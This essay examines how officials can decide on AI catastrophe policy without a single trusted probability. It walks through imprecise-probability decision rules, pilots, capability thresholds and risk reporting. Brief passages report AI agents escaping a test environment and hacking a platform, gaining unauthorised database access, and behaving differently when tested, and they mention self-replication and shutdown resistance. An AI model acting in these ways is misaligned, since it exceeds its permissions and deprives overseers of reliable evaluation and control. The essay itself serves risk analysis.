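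The 25% doesn't show what a court order would achieve. Stopping five companies indefinitely would be very expensive, so the order would have to remove a large share of the risk to be worth it, but developers outside the court's reach could carry on. Lawyers already doubted that anyone can sue over an existential threat before disaster strikes. The headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gave their answer as "Not So Fast".

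Part of the case doesn't depend on any p(doom) estimate. The plaintiffs describe AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and a separate agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. A judge can examine those events like any other alleged harm and order a remedy that fits them.

Some related lawsuits ask for less than a complete halt. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Oversight that still let OpenAI develop models would cost much less than a halt, so if it removed a similar share of the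 risk, it would break even at a much lower probability of catastrophe.

Using leaders' estimates in court could make future estimates less informative. An executive whose candid estimate of 25% is used in a lawsuit has good reason to give no number next time, and company lawyers may advise researchers to do the same. Published estimates from inside the companies could then fall even if nobody there had become less worried.

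## How can a decision be made without one trusted probability?

An official who has read everything published on AI catastrophe may still see no reason to prefer an estimate of 1% over one of 3%. Many philosophers and statisticians think the official can keep a range, even though comparing the risk with a policy's break-even probability seems to require a single number. Suppose the range is 0.3% to 10%, roughly from the superforecasters' median for AI extinction to Hubinger's estimate.

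Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes it as a committee whose members each hold one precise probability. The person believes only what all the members accept. This official's committee members agree that an AI catastrophe is less likely than rolling a six (17%), but disagree about whether it is more likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack (1.9%).

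A range can also show how much evidence there is. Hill imagines two urns of black and white balls. A million draws from the first have come up black half the time, but nobody knows the mix in the second. The natural probability of black is 50% for both, yet many people would rather bet on the first. Under standard decision theory, they should be indifferent. Their preference makes sense if they use 50% for the first urn and a range of 25% to 75% for the second.

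### Rules for choosing with a range

The three policies in the earlier example each remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do 100 units of damage. The table shows each policy's average gain or loss, after subtracting its cost, at the two ends of the official's range.

| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Net benefit if the risk is 0.3% | Net benefit if the risk is 10% |
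|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | +0.029 | +0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1% | −0.07 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 50% | −4.97 | −4 |

The cheapest policy is worthwhile at every probability in the range and the most expensive one at none, so the official needs no further rule to decide on those. The middle policy is worthwhile only in part of the range. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six rules for such cases.

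In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one of the best-known rules for deciding without a single probability, maximin expected utility. The official finds the lowest expected value that each option has anywhere in the range, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest value is −10 without the middle policy and −9.1 with it, both at a risk of 10%, so under this rule the official should adopt the policy. Although the rule doesn't ask the official to choose a probability, it gives the same answers here as assuming a 10% risk, because a higher risk makes both options worse.

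The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, in its simplest form, permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Adopting the middle policy is best above 1% and rejecting it is best below 1%, so the official may do either.

A related rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it at every probability. The two rules agree on yes-or-no votes but can disagree about compromises. Suppose a weaker version of the middle policy removes 4% of the risk at half the cost. It beats the full policy only if the risk is below 0.83%, and it beats doing nothing only if the risk is above 1.25%. It is therefore never the best of the three, so Levi's rule excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative beats it at every probability. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*,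 contrast both rules with maximin.

Hill objects that these rules use the same range for every decision. Someone who knows nothing about an urn might reasonably be very cautious about a bet with $1 billion at stake, but the same caution would be silly for $1. Hill proposes that a person hold several ranges, one inside another, with more confidence in the wider ones, and use a wider range when the stakes are higher. The proposal works with various rules for making a decision from the chosen range. Under the rule used in the table, the official is committed either way only if every probability in the range supports the same choice.

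| Range | Confidence in it | Cheapest policy | Middle policy | Most expensive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 4% | Low | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |
| 0.3% to 10% | Moderate | Adopt | Either | Reject |
| 0.001% to 30% | High | Either | Either | Reject |

Which row applies depends on how the official measures the stakes. If the stakes are the money a policy would cost, the cheapest policy belongs in the top row, the middle policy in the next and the most expensive in the last. The verdicts are then to adopt the cheapest, allow either choice on the middle one and reject the most expensive. If the stakes are what a catastrophe would destroy, all three decisions belong in the last row, and even the cheapest policy becomes optional. Hill lets the decision maker's attitude to caution determine which range goes with which stakes, so two people with identical beliefs can reach different verdicts.

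### When the policy might backfire

So far the official has known that each policy removes a tenth of the risk. In *a note against the maximality rule*, a hypothetical agent puts the probability that pausing AI would lower existential risk at between 45% and 65%. Suppose the official gives each of the three policies that same range of probabilities of working, and that each policy removes a tenth of the risk if it works and adds a tenth if it backfires. The expected effect of each policy then ranges from increasing the risk by 1% to reducing it by 3%.

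| Cost of the policy | Net benefit across both ranges | Maximin | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.101 to +0.299 | Reject (was adopt) | Either (was adopt) |
| 0.1 | −0.2 to +0.2 | Reject (was adopt) | Either |
| 5 | −5.1 to −4.7 | Reject | Reject |

Maximin favoured action when the worst case was a high risk left alone, but it now favours inaction because the worst case is a high risk that the policy increases.

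The changes are just as large under Hill's proposal. Suppose the official is confident enough in two narrower ranges to use them for a small decision. The ranges are 1.5% to 4% for the risk and 55% to 60% for the chance that a policy works. The official should still adopt the cheapest policy but should now reject the middle one. The middle policy would remove at most 2% of a 4% risk, or 0.08 units of expected loss, which is less than its cost of 0.1.

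Better knowledge of the cheapest policy would settle the vote on it, but better knowledge of p(doom) would not, because a policy with a 45% chance of working does harm on average at every level of risk. If the official could raise the low end of the estimated chance of success from 45% to 52%, the policy would again be worthwhile at every risk from 0.3% to 10%.

### Should a rational person have one number anyway?

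The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. He imagines someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers this person two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with an exact probability will take at least one, since A is attractive if the chance of rain is below 60% and B is attractive if it is above 40%. Levi's rule, however, permits the person to refuse A because rain may be likely, and then to refuse B because rain may be unlikely.

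Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose an old safety rule costs 0.2 units a year and a proposed replacement would remove just as much risk for 0.1. Officials who consider the two rules separately might keep the old one because the risk may be 10%, then reject the replacement because the risk may be 0.3%. Levi's rule permits each decision, but together they cost 0.1 units a year more than switching to the replacement, whatever the risk is.

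Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The practical remedy is to compare whole plans. If officials considered the two safety rules together, they would see that swapping them is better under every probability, and every decision rule described above would then forbid the wasteful combination.

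In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that maximin escapes the argument, because someone who follows it and plans ahead will take both bets. But maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a $1 bet returns $3 if it shows heads, which is a good bet at 50%. A friend offers to say whether the result matches a claim the bettor knows nothing about, where a match means either that the coin shows heads and the claim is true, or that it shows tails and the claim is false. After either answer, heads is exactly as likely as the claim or its opposite, so the bettor's range for heads becomes 0% to 100%, and maximin forbids the bet. A bettor who follows maximin and foresees this will pay the friend not to answer. That is an awkward policy for AI risk, where evidence is scarce.

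Some people would keep the range but always act on its midpoint. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it would be strange if it supported exact betting odds. The midpoint also depends on the scale. Halfway between 0.3% and 10% is 5.15% in ordinary percentages but 1.8% in log-odds, so a policy that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 3% would be adopted using the first midpoint but rejected using the second.

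### Paralysis

Wide probability ranges can make almost every action optional, as they did for the cheapest policy once there was a chance it would backfire. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, addresses a more general form of this problem, which is that we can't predict most consequences of any action. Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Holding a door open might delay a stranger long enough to cause an accident, or to prevent one. This is a simple case because we have no reason to expect either, and Greaves thinks we can treat the possibilities as cancelling out. In a complex case, there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Pausing AI is plausibly a complex case, since it would give safety researchers more time but might also hand the lead to less careful developers.

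Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that if indirect effects matter enormously and are this hard to foresee, maximality conflicts with many of the rankings effective altruists use to choose between causes. The obvious answer is to make a best estimate and act on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that Greaves thought this might turn out to be right, while Mogensen called it naive.

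Defenders of imprecise probability accept that some options are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), probability ranges are partly meant to represent this. *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes this suspended judgement from merely distrusting exact numbers. Suspended judgement may describe an official's beliefs correctly, but the official still has to vote. Levi's rule and maximality permit doing nothing only on the same terms as acting. When a rule permits both choices, the official can decide on other grounds, such as fairness or how easily a later government could undo the policy.

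A range also doesn't have to be so wide that it prevents every decision. The most expensive policy failed at every probability the official considered, with or without the chance of backfiring. Insisting on the widest possible range, 0% to 100%, creates a worse problem because, as the encyclopedia explains, ordinary evidence can never narrow it. Such evidence cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the values in between still fill the gap. A critic who refuses to exclude any probability of catastrophe would therefore have the same range after a century of safe AI.

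### Why 0.3% and not 0.2%?

The ends of a range can look as arbitrary as a single number. If 2% is too precise, so is "0.3% to 10%", and replacing it with a range of possible ranges raises the same problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical answer, which is to use the simplest model of belief that is good enough for the purpose.

The official can check whether the range is good enough for the decision by moving its ends. Assuming the policies work as intended, the bottom would have to fall from 0.3% to 0.01% before the cheapest policy became doubtful, and the top would have to rise from 10% to 50% before the most expensive one became permissible. Setting the bottom at 0.2% instead of 0.3% would therefore not change the decision.

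Maximin is more fragile than Levi's rule because it depends entirely on the top of the range. If the official widened the range to 60% to include one alarmed expert, maximin would recommend the most expensive policy, even if every other expert's estimate were below 10%. Under Levi's rule, that expert could make the policy permissible but not required. This is a good reason not to use maximin on estimates as easy to produce as a p(doom).

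### Three kinds of confidence

Intelligence agencies often attach a level of confidence to a probability, but the label can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate it into three:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgement rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to assumptions the analyst started with.
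- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate is likely to change if people keep investigating. The less it is likely to change, the more confidence it deserves in this sense.

Two decisions by American presidents show why the last of these matters. In 2007, intelligence officials told George W. Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was almost certainly part of a nuclear weapons programme, though they could not find the programme's other parts. In 2010 and 2011, Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.

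According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, officials had a higher probability estimate, better evidence and more agreement about al-Kibar than about bin Laden's suspected compound, yet Bush held back and Obama ordered a raid. The Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush could wait and learn more. Obama had spent months seeking better information. By spring 2011 his officials had run out of ways to get it, and each week of delay gave the compound's occupants another chance to leave.

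Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue, and varied both the probability and the three kinds of confidence. Each kind separately affected how participants judged the decisions. In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could tell the three apart when making forecasts, without special training.

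Estimates of AI catastrophe score differently on each:

| Kind of confidence | Score for estimates of AI catastrophe | Consequence for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | Low: they depend heavily on assumptions about whether people can keep control | Weakens the case for policies that impose heavy burdens |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Low: the middle half of the 2022 experts ran from 0.25% to 12% | Favours policies that are worthwhile across most of that range |
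| Responsiveness to new information | Fairly high for the next few years: the best early indicators would close only a little of the gap between sceptics and worried experts | Weakens the case for waiting until experts agree |

The last score applies only to the overall risk. Researchers can learn within months whether a particular safeguard works, so an official might reasonably wait for that result without waiting for a better estimate of p(doom).

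### Looking for plans that rarely fail

Robert Lempert and other analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making for problems such as planning water supplies in a changing climate. The method starts with a plan instead of a probability. Analysts test the plan against many possible futures, find the conditions under which it fails, then revise it and test it again.

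The official would find that the middle policy fails if the risk is below 1%. If the policy might backfire, it also fails at a risk of 10% unless its chance of working is above 55%. If the main danger is that development will move abroad, the official could make the policy conditional on other countries adopting the same rule, a change the official would not have found by getting a better estimate of p(doom).

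Analysts who use this approach often compare plans by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved in the same future. If the middle policy is certain to remove a tenth of the risk, adopting it can cause a regret of at most 0.07 units and rejecting it up to 0.9, so adopting it is safer. If it might backfire, adopting and rejecting it have the same largest regret, 0.2. If the cheapest policy might backfire, the largest regret is 0.101 for adopting it and 0.299 for rejecting it. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the cheapest policy, which maximin rejects.

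Some precautions, such as better hospital security, need hardly any estimate of the risk from AI. In an introduction to disaster research that Sempere edited, Nathaniel Cooke notes that the outcome of a disaster usually depends more on people's vulnerability than on the hazard itself. Cooke also describes ways to keep one failure from spreading, such as adding buffers and loosening the links between systems. But safety features can add complexity that causes new failures, or lead managers to take more risks.

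Reversible measures also leave room to correct mistakes about the risk. A government can cut short a three-month delay to an AI model's release, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) compares trials of AI systems to drug trials, which start small and expand as researchers learn about side effects. Even a reversible delay does permanent harm if it holds up a medicine that would have saved lives, and temporary rules tend to outlast their purpose unless they have an expiry date.

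### Deciding in advance what would change the policy

A legislature that can't agree on the present risk may still agree on what to do if the evidence changes. Suppose officials think an AI system is ten times as likely to copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Seeing this happen would multiply the estimated odds of catastrophe by ten and move the official's range from 0.3%–10% to about 3%–53%. If the policies work as intended, the middle policy would then be worthwhile at every probability in that range, and the most expensive one would become permissible.

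The legislature could pass the middle policy now but have it take effect only after such an event. Sceptics would lose little by voting for it, because they don't expect the event to happen. Worried members would get a policy they could not have passed outright.

AI companies already make commitments of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers mostly judge risk by capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for a response. Some developers stop a model's release or further development when it reaches a threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that people get around.

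A threshold avoids stating a probability, but whoever sets it still has to judge how dangerous the ability it covers is. It also works only if people notice when a model has crossed it. Casper and Mindermann report that some AI systems recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The AI testing group Apollo Research noticed this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A better trigger might therefore require action whenever a developer can't show that a dangerous ability is absent.

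Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves, and Casper and Mindermann note that some have revised their safety frameworks after models crossed the earlier ones. A threshold written into law would be harder to change at the last minute.

### What is a pilot worth?

Paying for information makes sense only if it could change the decision. The version of the middle policy discussed earlier has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, so it breaks even at 5%.

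Suppose a group of countries could first try the policy on a small scale. The pilot can show whether AI development moves to less careful companies, which is the most likely way for the policy to backfire, but it can't show whether the policy prevents extinction. Assume the pilot's result is correct 80% of the time.

If the risk is 5%, the policy gains 0.4 units when it works and loses 0.6 when it backfires, so its expected gain is zero. With the pilot, there is a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) that the policy works and the pilot result is good, and an 8% chance (0.4 × 0.2) that the policy backfires despite a good pilot result. If the result is bad, the governments drop the policy. The expected gain is therefore 0.48 × 0.4 − 0.08 × 0.6, or 0.144 units, which is about $6 trillion at the earlier valuation of American lives.

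| Probability of catastrophe | Adopt without a pilot | Adopt only after a good result | Most the pilot is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.08 | −0.016 | 0 |
| 2% | −0.06 | +0.024 | 0.024 |
| 5% | 0 | +0.144 | 0.144 |
| 8% | +0.06 | +0.264 | 0.204 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the pilot is worthless because the policy isn't worth adopting even after a good result. Someone who estimates 2% and someone who estimates 8% disagree about whether to adopt the policy now, but both should be willing to pay for the pilot. If the pilot costs little, it lowers the break-even probability from 5% to about 1.4%.

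Delay reduces this advantage. If waiting for the result halved the policy's effect on the risk, the break-even probability with a pilot would be about 2.8%, and the person whose estimate is 2% should no longer want the policy, with or without a pilot. The 80% accuracy is also an assumption, though researchers could check it on earlier regulations whose effects they know.

### How risk managers report what they don't know

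Professional risk managers face the same shortage of evidence. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that nobody has properly worked out how to use expert judgement instead. Casper and Mindermann say that assessing this risk is more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. They suggest studying abilities that AI systems would need before humans could lose control of them, such as self-replication and resisting shutdown. Experiments on these abilities provide evidence about parts of the danger, but they don't show that current systems could escape human control altogether.

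They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary or useless, but people who wait for clear evidence may act too late. Nuclear engineers deal with this by tracing how a series of failures could lead to an accident that has never happened, and estimating the chance of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to AI. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as 0.1% to 1% or 1% to 10%, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The method is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor, because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never imagined.

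Ranges that broad are often precise enough. An assessor who could place the risk between 1% and 10% could decide how to vote on the middle policy without choosing a number within that range, provided the policy works as intended.

The EU's code of practice is even more permissive. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a developer may report a risk as a probability distribution, as a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, or just as "moderate". A legislator could not compare "moderate" with any of the break-even points above.

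Climate scientists report likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises the research for governments, asks its authors to rate the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Those ratings determine a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The terms for likelihood have fixed meanings, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means 10% or less.

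On the IPCC's scales, the official's range for AI catastrophe would be rated "very unlikely", with low confidence. The confidence rating is useful because it shows that the evidence is thin and the experts disagree. The likelihood term is too coarse because it covers zero to 10%, which includes the break-even points of both the cheapest and the middle policy. A report to a legislature would be more useful if it gave the range as "0.3% to 10%, low confidence", listed the assumptions that account for the difference between the two ends, and stated which of the policies up for a vote are worthwhile across the whole range.
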